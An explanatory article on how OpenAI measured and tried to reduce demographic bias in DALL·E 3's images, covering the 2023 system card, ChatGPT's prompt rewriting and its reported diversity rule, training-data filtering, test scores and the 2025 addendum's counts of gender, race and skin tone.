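# The DALL·E 3 system card of 2023: how OpenAI measured and tried to reduce demographic bias in generated images

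## How did DALL·E 3 decide what the people in its images look like?

DALL·E 3 is an image generator that the American company OpenAI released in October 2023. A user describes a picture in a written prompt, and the model produces a new image to match. OpenAI trained the model on captioned images, some publicly available and some licensed, and built it into ChatGPT, its chat assistant. OpenAI's main public account of the model's risks is the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, dated 3 October 2023. A system card is a developer's public report on the risks, tests and safeguards of an AI system it has put into use.

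In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that DALL·E 3 tended by default to show people who appeared White, female and young. Defaults matter because many prompts are underspecified, meaning that they ask for people, such as "a doctor", without stating their gender, race or age. An image has to give the doctor some appearance, so the model fills in the missing details from patterns in its training images, and it may do so in much the same way each time.

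Generated images can be biased in two ways. The headcount can be skewed, for example if 90 of 100 images of doctors showed men. People can also be depicted in stereotyped ways, which counting them would not reveal. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, found that an earlier version of DALL·E included signs of poverty in images of "a family in Kenya" but not in images of "a family in California". DALL·E 3 showed a similar bias in clothing. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, requested images of people of 206 nationalities doing five everyday activities and judged that 31% of DALL·E 3's images showed traditional dress, including some images of people playing football.

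A single word can also produce both forms. *A Friendly Face* (2023) studied what image models default to when a prompt is underspecified. It found that an earlier DALL·E produced older and darker-skinned faces for "poor" than for any other adjective tested.

### The 2022 forerunner and the missing women

OpenAI had already tried to make the people in its images more diverse with DALL·E 2, the previous model. In July 2022, it announced a technique that applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, giving "firefighter" as an example. OpenAI said the technique worked "at the system level", meaning in the software around the model, but did not describe the mechanism. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds when the technique was on. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the increase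 could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure is also based on users' perceptions, which are less precise than a count of the people in the images.

The training data caused a separate problem. Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures with classifiers, programs that sort images into categories. The company set these filters to let through as few such pictures as possible, and they discarded roughly 5% of the data, most of it harmless. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that this filtering made women less represented. The company trained two copies of GLIDE, an older image model, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. Filtering had also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions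 by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexualised settings more often, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

To correct the effect of filtering on DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability *p* that a given image came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one, and then multiplied the image's weight in training by *p*/(1 − *p*). An image with *p* = 0.8 therefore counted four times as much. This gave more influence to the kinds of pictures that the filters had made rarer, and the changes in frequency for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1% in either direction. The method corrected only the bias that filtering had introduced, so any tilt towards male chief executives in the original data remained.

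For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent imagery in the training data and added narrower ones for particular categories such as graphic sexualisation. According to the card, this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but the card gives no figures. By default, the finished model did generate women more often than men, which is consistent with the claim. However, OpenAI published no comparison with a DALL·E 3 trained under the old filters, so the size of the effect is unknown.

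### From the user's words to the image

OpenAI mainly addressed the skew it had found by changing the text that reached the model. Unlike changing the training data, this did not alter the model itself. The card's example is the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian".

The user types those words into ChatGPT, where they follow the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from OpenAI that the user doesn't see. GPT-4, the language model that ran ChatGPT at the time, processes both and writes a longer description with a setting, a style and details of the person. ChatGPT sends this description to DALL·E 3, which makes the image from it and never receives the user's own sentence. The card shows images of veterinarians from before and after OpenAI tuned the instructions to reduce bias, but it does not include the rewritten prompts. One prompt might have described a Black woman holding a stethoscope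 to a puppy, and another a Hispanic man with a cat on his table, though these examples are invented.

When the software developer Simon Willison asked for a "super posh pelican" watching the Monaco Grand Prix, ChatGPT expanded his request into four different prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image (Willison, 2023, *Now add a walrus*). Users could read each prompt by clicking on its picture.

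OpenAI calls adding such details "grounding." A grounded prompt gives the image model specifics to follow, which keeps it from falling back on its defaults. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT rewrote a prompt this way only if it wasn't already grounded. The same step removed the names of public figures and described branded objects generically. OpenAI also tested having a second language model rewrite the prompt again, but launched with only a tuned system prompt for speed and user experience.

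The weakness of this approach is that the image model keeps its defaults, which return whenever ChatGPT's rewritten prompt leaves out gender or ancestry. Reducing the bias therefore depends on how ChatGPT is instructed to rewrite prompts.

### The diversity rule

OpenAI did not publish those instructions. The wording below comes from copies that circulated within days of the launch, and the company never confirmed it. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* includes one copy, and its passage on people matches the one Willison published in October 2023.

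In that October version, ChatGPT had to state a descent and a gender for each person in every image, in direct terms that described physical form. It had to change only the descriptions of humans, keep the number of people the user had requested, and leave memes and the origins of fictional characters alone. Its choices had to be "grounded in reality"; for example, the people in a given occupation should not all be of one gender or race. It could use "various" and "diverse" only for groups of more than three. A prompt printed in the system card, in a passage about fictitious news events, slightly corroborates this account. It describes a crowd of protesters "of various genders and descents", which the reported rule would allow.

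A later, stricter version instructed ChatGPT to use all possible descents with equal probability, giving Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White as examples, and to stop using the words "various" and "diverse". *System Prompt of ChatGPT*, a web page that collects dated copies, lists this version under 7 November 2023. Conitzer and Leben quote nearly the same words from a copy dated 16 December in an essay for the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

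The six-word list doesn't fit well with the strict requirement of equal probability. "Caucasian" and "White" are usually synonyms, so drawing evenly from the list would produce a description of a white person a third of the time and never one of an East Asian person. But the six words were only examples, and the text included no mechanism for drawing at random, so the actual shares depended on what GPT-4 happened to write.

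Conitzer and Leben compare the rule with other targets a developer might choose, using American doctors as an example. If each of five census groups is equally likely to appear, 20% of the doctors in the images will be Black. The figure is 14% if the images match the US population and 6% if they match the profession. With no correction, it may be lower still. The December rule amounts to the 20% policy, which is hard to reconcile with the neighbouring instruction to stay grounded in reality, unless "reality" means only that occupations are demographically mixed.

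### What else changed when a word was added

OpenAI conceded in the card that automatic rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and go against what the user wanted. Three figures in the card illustrate these problems.

One pair of images shows an elderly man with a newspaper in a park. The prompts are identical except that the second includes the word "Japanese". Adding the word changed the man's ethnicity, as intended, but it also changed the blurred scenery behind him, because the image model applied the word to the place as well as to his ancestry.

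In another example, the prompt described a woman playing the violin in a small concert venue beside a man with a guitar, and gave his descent but not hers. When the man was "Asian", the violinist looked Asian too, but when he was "African", her appearance did not change to match. An attribute given for one person can therefore affect how another looks, though not consistently. This may be part of why the reported rule required a descent for *each* person.

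When one prompt described a kingdom of tiny potato kings, the rewritten version added two people among the potato citizens, a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles. OpenAI called this over-grounding and said it was a problem particularly in early versions. The reported instruction to adjust only descriptions of humans would have been the natural fix.

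These are single examples, and the card gives no rate for any of them. The first two still suggest a limit to the whole approach, since adding a word such as "Japanese" can improve the demographic balance of the people shown but also give the same image a stereotyped setting.

### The rule disappears from ChatGPT

Conitzer and Leben report that by January 2024, a month after the December copy, OpenAI had removed the equal-probability rule from ChatGPT's system prompt, with "some obvious effects" on pictures of basketball players and scientists. They do not know why and could point to no public explanation from OpenAI. The dated copies in *System Prompt of ChatGPT* support their account. The rule is present on 7 November 2023, absent on 20 February 2024 and still absent on 3 October 2024. The remaining image instructions dealt mostly with real people, copyrighted characters and the styles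 of artists who had worked after 1912.

The number of images per request also fell. The October 2023 text set a default of four, with captions as diverse as possible, but the limit was two by November and one by February 2024. Users who saw one veterinarian at a time, instead of four different ones side by side, could notice a skew only by repeating the request many times.

GPT-4 sometimes added diversity to prompts even without the rule. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 and found that the rewrite could change "a group of rich people" to "a diverse group", but added no such word to "rich people". Rewrites of "a successful person" didn't specify ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model's defaults determined them. Baum and Villasenor inferred that certain phrases triggered a filter. GPT-4 may instead simply have tended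 to write "diverse group", and the published copies of the system prompt are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini assistant's ability to generate images of people after users had received images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Conitzer had found by then that OpenAI's rule was gone.

### Other routes to the same model

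All this, including the examples in the card, concerns ChatGPT, but many people used DALL·E 3 in other ways. The card notes that the developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model, had different safeguards from ChatGPT in some cases and could give different results.

GPT-4 also rewrote every prompt sent through the developer interface. According to OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E 3?* (2023), developers could not switch this off, though they could include instructions to the rewriter in the prompt. OpenAI's stated purpose was to improve image quality, since detailed prompts gave better images. But the rewrites also named people's ancestry, even after ChatGPT no longer had the rule. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected rewrites in January 2025 for *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. In one, "A family"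 became a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and children who were Black, South Asian and Middle-Eastern. This is only one example out of thousands, but it closely follows the old ChatGPT pattern.

Rewriting on this route could also introduce stereotypes. In the same collection, the rewrite of a request for an Australian opposition politician added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. Alsudais found the word "traditional" in 88% of the rewrites for couples cooking at home and in about 1% of those for people working on a laptop. The word appeared in half of the rewrites that produced images of traditional dress and in 17% of the rest. Some of those uses may describe the meal rather than the clothes, so the figures show an association but don't establish causation. Urman and colleagues tested causation by giving original and rewritten prompts to image models that do no rewriting.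 The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures, but they came from a later OpenAI system, not from DALL·E 3's.

Microsoft offered the model to business customers through its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the rewriting was compulsory there too, and its goal was "more diverse and higher-quality images". The same document records that Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 from the service on 4 March 2026.

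Microsoft's consumer products, Bing Chat and Bing Image Creator, are the least documented route to DALL·E 3. On 2 October 2023, users began posting images, many of them cartoons, that contained the words "ethnically ambiguous", often misspelt, though nobody had typed them. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, traces the posts through to late November, when one showed Homer Simpson with a garbled version of the phrase. Users concluded that hidden software was adding racial terms to their prompts and that the image model sometimes included those terms as captions. This would explain the images well, but the entry relies on users' posts and cites no confirmation from Microsoft or OpenAI. The reported ChatGPT rule called for direct terms and didn't include the phrase. If the users were right, the words they saw probably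 came from a different set of instructions.

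## What did OpenAI measure before release, and what did it conclude?

OpenAI's evidence on demographic bias is a count of images from a pre-release trial, some before-and-after pictures and a set of test scores. For the trial, OpenAI gave a prototype, DALL·E 3-early, to small numbers of "alpha" users in ChatGPT and trusted users on Discord. It found that the people in the resulting images mostly looked White, young and female, so it tuned ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting prompts.

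### The alpha trial

OpenAI gives the percentages behind this finding only in a chart in the card's appendix, and does not say how many images it counted. The card's figure of more than 100,000 requests comes from a separate search for public figures in the alpha data.

OpenAI counted an image with several people only once per attribute, but the card doesn't explain how. A picture of nine men and one woman might have added one to the total for men, which would ignore the woman, or one to the total for each gender, which would give her the same weight as the nine men combined.

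Neither method records who the picture is about. In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2025) had ChatGPT and DALL·E 3 illustrate 20 short scenes about a judge. Every judge was a White man, but 12 of the pictures had a woman in the background. Counting images that contain women would therefore have given 60%.

The chart is also weak support for OpenAI's claim that DALL·E 3 draws White, young and female people *by default*, because alpha users could specify whom they wanted in an image. A request for a young woman in a red dress would add to the "young" and "female" totals regardless of the model's defaults. OpenAI doesn't say whether it excluded such requests, or whether the chart combines ChatGPT and Discord users, whose prompts may have reached the model in different forms. These objections come from reading the card,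 not from a published critique.

### Judging race and gender from a face

OpenAI cites FairFace next to the alpha result. FairFace is a dataset of labelled faces that researchers also use to train a classifier. OpenAI doesn't state in the card that it ran this classifier on its images, but that is the most likely reason for the citation.

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 images for the *FairFace* dataset, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They sorted the faces into seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They started from US Census categories but dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. Three paid online workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and at least two had to agree on a label for it to be kept. The labels therefore record how people look to strangers,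 which may differ from how they describe themselves.

The classifier is fairly accurate by this standard. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, report that on photographs of real people it was right about gender 97% of the time, race 90% and age 73%. Most of the age mistakes were between neighbouring age groups. For generated faces, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95–96% accuracy for race and over 99% for gender. That test counted the race and gender named in the prompt, such as "a group of three Black women", as the correct answer. Faces may be harder to classify when the prompt leaves race open.

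Wei and colleagues merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into one category because the classifier performed poorly on some of them. Nineteen human raters also often confused these three groups with one another, though they identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy. This makes OpenAI's remedy harder to check, because the reported diversity rule later listed Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and South Asian people among its examples. A count of faces could show whether fewer people looked White, but it would be a poor guide to how many looked Hispanic rather than Middle Eastern.

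Images without a clear face cause further errors. Lyu, Yang and colleagues had people label 6,000 images from three other models for *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025). The annotators could not determine anyone's gender in about 12% of the images, often because the picture showed several people, nobody or only someone's back. None of the seven automatic detectors tested fully captured the bias that the human labels revealed, and the worst overestimated it by 26.95%. FairFace was among the most accurate.

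Some researchers also object in principle to this kind of labelling. OpenAI researchers used FairFace in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), but wrote in the same paper that race and gender classifications have "inherent problems". Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that predicting a person's gender undermines that person's authority to say what it is. This objection applies less strongly to generated images, because they depict no real person whom a classifier could misgender and the only gender they contain is the one viewers perceive. But Dong and Wang also object that such tools reinforce the idea that gender is binary and can be read from a face.

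*Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) likewise notes that generated people have no inner identity, and warns that human and automatic labelling both have their own biases. In the card, OpenAI mostly respects the distinction between appearance and identity by referring to people who "appear" White, female and youthful. On this evidence, labelling error is unlikely to fully explain a large skew towards White women, but it would make any finer breakdown less reliable.

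### Before-and-after pictures

OpenAI illustrated the effect of its tuning with two sets of pictures. One is the set of veterinarian portraits already mentioned.

The other set tested a harder request, for four images of two people who worked at "The Bank of the People" and had "we the people" signs. OpenAI used the pre-tuning images to illustrate how similar DALL·E 3's images could be when it received the same vague prompt repeatedly. According to the caption, a request like this can bypass the added diversity "via the chat context", though OpenAI doesn't explain how.

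At most, such pairs show that the tuned system could produce more varied people. They are weak evidence of how often it did, because the samples are tiny and OpenAI doesn't say how it chose them. A small set can look balanced by chance. If a model draws women in 75% of portraits, about 21% of sets of four will have two women and two men.

### Stereotypes without a count

The card also describes several biases that OpenAI did not quantify. One is a general tendency towards "a Western point-of-view", for which it gives no example.

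OpenAI also shows images of a deaf scientist, a deaf artist, a blind woman reading Braille and a blind athlete running with a guide. It reports that literal signs of disability were common, such as coverings over the eyes or ears, which most blind and deaf people don't wear.

OpenAI also found that DALL·E 3 tended to give people conventionally beautiful faces and bodies. Its example prompts include a person with a "fit and healthy body type" preparing for a run, an overweight man eating a salad, and three women climbing stairs. Only the last prompt doesn't specify a body type. The second already contains a stereotype, since it pairs being overweight with eating salad. If ChatGPT wrote that prompt, the language model contributed to the bias as well as the image model.

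Attractiveness can be estimated, at least roughly, with models trained on people's ratings of faces. Wei and colleagues did this for eight image models and found that, when the prompt named no emotion, only 3.4% of the faces fell into the low-attractiveness group. DALL·E 3 was not one of the eight, and the ratings reflect the tastes of particular groups of people, but a similar count would have given readers of the card some idea of how strongly DALL·E 3 favored attractive faces.

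OpenAI's formal tests of demographic bias covered only race and gender. They left out disability, body type and age, although a skew toward youth was one of the three found in the alpha trial. The reported diversity rule did not require an age either. There was already some reason to worry about less-studied biases. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* had found that many kinds of stereotypes persisted in DALL·E 2 despite OpenAI's safeguards, and suggested that the company had paid more attention to occupations because researchers had studied them most.

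### The test scores

The card's text gives only six numbers on demographic bias, all of them scores. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's original instructions with tuned ones, testing each alone and with a second language model that rewrote the prompt again. The second model was either GPT-4 or a version of the older GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. The last column of the table below is calculated from the card's scores.

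| ChatGPT's instructions | Second rewriting step | Score | Gain over the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | 60.8 | – |
| Untuned | GPT-4 | 71.6 | 10.8 |
| Untuned | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 10.3 |
| Tuned (released version) | None | 64.0 | 3.2 |
| Tuned | GPT-4 | 75.3 | 14.5 |
| Tuned | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 77.1 | 16.3 |

Tuning the instructions alone raised the score by 3.2 points. Adding a second rewriting step raised it by 10 to 11 points with the untuned instructions and by 11 to 13 with the tuned ones. The untuned instructions with a second step scored higher than the tuned instructions without one.

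OpenAI nevertheless prioritized speed and user experience and released the version that scored 64.0. That version gained 3.2 points, about a fifth of the 16.3-point gain that OpenAI had shown was possible.

The scores combine accuracy on several sub-tasks, and OpenAI cautions that they are meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 64.0 therefore doesn't mean that 64% of images were unbiased, and the scores don't show that OpenAI removed a fifth of the bias it could have.

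The 3.2-point gain may also be partly noise. The card gives neither the number of test prompts nor a margin of error, but OpenAI used sets of 500 prompts in its tests for public figures. If the bias test was about that size and marked each prompt right or wrong, chance could easily produce a three-point gap between two versions. Running both versions on the same prompts would reduce that uncertainty. The larger gains from a second step are harder to attribute to chance.

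### Prompts instead of images

OpenAI scored the prompts as rewritten by ChatGPT, not the generated images. According to OpenAI, the demographic tests checked whether ChatGPT added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and how those additions were distributed. OpenAI could therefore test new instructions without generating images, and it didn't need a face classifier to identify gender and race when a prompt said "a Hispanic woman".

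Checking only the prompts can miss bias in the images, because an image doesn't always match its prompt. *DebiasPI* (2025) tested DALL·E 3 with prompts that included lists of races, or of races and genders. In 93 of 200 cases, the model drew two panels showing a person before and after career success. Both panels should have shown the same person, but sometimes the race or gender changed. In 14 of these images the skin tone changed, always from darker to lighter.

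OpenAI did measure images for other risks:

- **Public figures:** In a test with 500 artificial prompts, 2.5% of the prototype's images showed a public figure, compared with none from the release version. With 500 difficult prompts from the alpha trial, the rate for the release version was about 0.7%.
- **Sexualised images:** On prompts designed to provoke unintended sexual content, the rate for the release version was 0.7%.

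The card contains no equivalent figure for demographics. OpenAI had already counted the race, gender and age of people in the alpha images and could have repeated the count with the tuned system, but it published no second chart. It also did not publish the test prompts, the sub-tasks or the distribution of race and gender it measured in the rewrites. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test or check how closely its results match the images.

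### An ideal without a definition

OpenAI says that the scores capture "our idealized behavior" but doesn't define that ideal, so the same rewrites could earn a high or a low score depending on which policy OpenAI had in mind. Conitzer and Leben, for example, compare three targets for the share of Black doctors: 20% for equal probability, 14% to match the population and 6% to match the profession. If ChatGPT described 14 Black doctors in 100 prompts, it would meet the population target, fall short of equal probability and exceed the profession's share.

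OpenAI says that versions with a second rewriting step followed its guidelines better and wrote "more varied prompts". This suggests a more even demographic mix but doesn't show how even. Conitzer and Leben think the best case is for matching either the population, which would show the world as it ought to be, or the profession, which would show it as it is. They accept that someone could defend giving each group equal probability as compensation for past unfairness. They also note that the choice of categories is contentious, since the US Census has long counted people of Middle Eastern descent as White and many of them object.

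OpenAI responds that it deliberately chose to show a broad range of people when a prompt doesn't specify demographics, and that the result may not match the population of any particular culture or region. Ferreira supports part of this, arguing that a generic scene such as "a technology conference" has no correct demographic mix because a conference in Silicon Valley would look different from one in Nairobi. That is a reason not to treat US statistics as a universal standard, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI decided which prompts to mark as correct, and a scoring system needs a rule for that.

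Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this criticism in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*. They reviewed studies of bias in image generators and found that most did not defend their choice of target. They argue that anyone who claims to have achieved fairness should name a target, justify it, and state in advance how large a deviation is acceptable. OpenAI did not claim to have achieved fairness with DALL·E 3, but its card gives no score that the system had to reach before release.

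*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) presents a system in which the user sets an explicit target, such as equal shares of light, medium and dark skin. A language model then writes a separate prompt for each group. This is the same basic technique as ChatGPT's rewriting, but anyone can compare the images with the stated target.

### OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI concluded that bias remained an issue for DALL·E 3 and other generative models "both with and without mitigations". The model could still reinforce stereotypes or work less well for some groups. OpenAI had studied only the images themselves, not the settings in which people would use them. It planned to refine its approach, partly by helping users customise how ChatGPT worked with DALL·E 3. Smith and colleagues similarly call prompt-based remedies in general "a superficial patch rather than a cure".

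The card's reporting was thin, as was most developers' reporting. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded 186 of developers' release reports for AI models on a scale from 0 to 3. A report earned 1 for a vague mention of a topic, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. OpenAI's releases averaged 1.47 on bias, and all developers' releases from the last quarter of 2023, when the card appeared, averaged 0.82. The card's table of scores would probably earn a 2. The scale measures how much a developer disclosed, not whether the test was sound, so a table of prompt scores can earn the same grade as a count of the people in the finished images.

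## What did OpenAI find when it counted people in DALL·E 3's images?

When a prompt asked DALL·E 3 for one person, 86% of the people in the finished images looked male, 90% looked White and almost none looked Black. These figures come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, dated 25 March 2025. The addendum is about 4o image generation, DALL·E 3's successor built into GPT-4o, and uses the older model as the baseline. OpenAI concluded that the new system was less biased on every metric.

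### How the count worked

OpenAI used underspecified prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times and used automated labelling for gender, race and skin tone. For race, it cites the FairFace dataset and reports results in that dataset's seven categories. For skin tone, it cites the ten-shade Monk scale but reports only four bands, and it doesn't explain where it drew the lines between them.

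The simplest statistic is the share of people in each category across all the prompts. OpenAI considers this hard to interpret and puts more weight on two others. One is the frequency of heterogeneous outputs, the percentage of prompts whose 20 images show more than one category of an attribute. One woman among 19 men is enough. The other is Shannon entropy, which is 0 when everyone falls into one category and 1 when people are spread evenly over all of them.

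According to a footnote, DALL·E 3 ran through a "tool call", and a prompt sometimes didn't lead to one. This means a chat model received each test prompt and did not always request an image. The results therefore reflect both DALL·E 3 and any rewriting by the chat model.

### DALL·E 3 against its successor

| Share of people | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
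|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
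| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Black people rose from 0% to 19% of individuals, accounting for most of the fall in the White share. The skin-tone labels support this, since dark skin rose from 0% to 12%. The new system's images were more varied overall, but East Asian people became rarer and Southeast Asian people stayed at 0%.

For groups, DALL·E 3's shares of men and women add up to only 96%, although OpenAI says it rescaled all the numbers to total 100%. Rounding two figures can't produce a four-point gap. The cause may be a misprint, or the labelling may have left some people without a gender. Even if the missing 4% were all women, men would still be the majority.

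| Measure of variety | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts showing more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompts showing more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Prompts showing more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| Entropy, gender | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Entropy, race | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
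| Entropy, skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The high percentages for groups are weaker evidence of diversity than the results for individuals, because twenty pictures of three construction workers contain 60 people, at least one of whom is likely to differ from the rest. For about two-thirds of the prompts for individuals, DALL·E 3 drew the same gender in all the images.

### Why the entropy is so low

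The entropy figures seem at first to contradict the shares. For two categories with shares *p* and *q*, entropy is −(*p* log₂ *p* + *q* log₂ *q*). A split of 86% men and 14% women therefore has an entropy of about 0.58, but OpenAI reports 0.17.

The likely reason is that OpenAI calculated entropy separately for each prompt and then averaged the results. If 86 prompts produced only men and 14 produced only women, the images overall would be 86% male, with an entropy of 0.58, but each prompt's entropy would be zero, and so would the average. This is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't describe the step, but the other statistics fit it. If every prompt had the same 14% chance of producing a woman in each image, about 95% of prompts would produce both men and women within 20 images, but only 35% did.

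On the same assumption, the 35% of prompts that gave a mix of genders must have had an average entropy of about 0.49, since prompts that gave only one gender have an entropy of zero. That corresponds roughly to a split of 18 to 2. So even when DALL·E 3 varied the gender, it usually did so in only a few of the images.

For race, the shares for individuals imply an entropy of about 0.21 when scaled for seven categories. OpenAI reports 0.13, so the gap is much smaller than for gender. Whether DALL·E 3 drew a man or a woman apparently depended heavily on the prompt, while it came closer to drawing white people by default whatever the prompt.

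### Depictions that should not vary

OpenAI also ran prompts for which it expected uniform results, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person", and checked how often the people in the images had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92%, and 4o image generation, which also improved on the measures of variety, scored 97%. This test matters because a system could do well on the measures of variety simply by varying everyone's race, including that of historical figures, as Google's Gemini had done in 2024.

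OpenAI says 4o image generation "saturates" this evaluation, meaning there is little room left to improve. But OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used, and some of the misses may be labelling errors. The example of the "stereotypical" Indian person also shows that an image can pass if the person in it looks Indian, regardless of what the image implies about Indian people.

### Female in 2023, male in 2025

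Like the 2023 system card, the addendum reports that DALL·E 3 mostly drew White people. But it reverses the card's finding that the model drew women by default, and it has no results for age. The addendum refers to the card when discussing OpenAI's choices about representation, but it doesn't mention the reversal.

The 2023 and 2025 results most plausibly differ because they came from different prompts. The 2023 finding came from alpha users' own requests, while OpenAI chose the prompts for the 2025 figures. The published examples of those prompts include doctors and construction workers. Most prompts for individuals produced only one gender, so the total depended heavily on which prompts OpenAI chose. Using more prompts for nurses and fewer for construction workers could have given a very different figure for the same model.

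The diversity rule was gone from ChatGPT by early 2024, which may help explain why so many people looked White, but it explains the male majority less well. Before OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions, it had observed that the images tended to show women by default, so dropping the rule should have brought that default back. The chat model may instead have started writing men into its prompts, but OpenAI published none of the rewritten prompts from the test.

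Labelling is an unlikely cause. OpenAI cites FairFace in both documents, and that classifier makes too few errors about gender to turn a mostly female set of images into one that is 86% male. OpenAI may have changed how it counts images with several people, but this makes little difference to pictures of one person. The image model itself may also have changed, since the alpha trial used a prototype. OpenAI has not said which explanation is right.

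### What the addendum leaves out

OpenAI did not publish the list of prompts, say how many there were, or give results for individual prompts, so readers cannot tell whether women were missing from most subjects or only from certain occupations.

OpenAI also gave no error rates for the labelling and no margins of error. The rise in the Black share is too large for small errors to explain, but the rise in the Latino share from 1% to 5% is less certain, because Latino faces are hard to label reliably. OpenAI did not say when it made the DALL·E 3 images or which chat model wrote their prompts. The figures are still much more informative than the prompt scores in the 2023 card.

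OpenAI wrote that the new system still mainly produced men. The company planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, and to measure progress on gender using heterogeneous outputs and entropy. It said that the data did not point to a single "correct" balance, and that it eventually wanted results for underspecified prompts to reflect the user's location.

### The 2026 system cards

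OpenAI's next reports contain neither measure, nor any other figures on the gender, race, skin tone or age of the people in ordinary images. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, focuses on whether the system blocks prohibited pictures. In its main test, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and the system either produced an acceptable image or caught the bad one 99.1% of the time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, breaks down similar results by area, such as sexual, hateful and political content, and tests whether differences from the previous model are statistically significant.

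Low use does not explain the omission. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people were creating 4 billion images a week with its products by November.

Outsiders can still do this kind of count. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested GPT Image 1.5, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. Balestrio ran four short prompts, all containing the word "photorealistic", 400 times each on each system, producing 3,200 images. Balestrio then used DeepFace, a face-analysis library, to estimate gender, race and age.

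| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The two systems defaulted to opposite genders, but both drew mostly White people (96.9% for GPT Image 1.5 and 95.9% for Gemini). GPT Image 1.5 also tended to draw young adults, with an average estimated age of 31.7.

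These results show that the choice of prompts can change the overall share of men. GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men for "a person" and mostly women for "someone", though the two mean nearly the same thing. Without "someone", its overall share of men would have been 85% instead of 71%. Different prompts could therefore explain the conflict between OpenAI's own findings, although results from a later model can't prove it.

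The study's 96.9% White share is far above the 67% that OpenAI reported for 4o image generation, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's models became less diverse after March 2025. The prompts and the labelling software were different, and Balestrio reached the model through Microsoft's Azure service instead of ChatGPT. The labels are also rough, since DeepFace recognised only two genders, and the study treats its output as a consistent proxy rather than the truth. OpenAI could have made a fair comparison by running its 2025 test on the newer model and publishing the result.

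### The end of DALL·E 3

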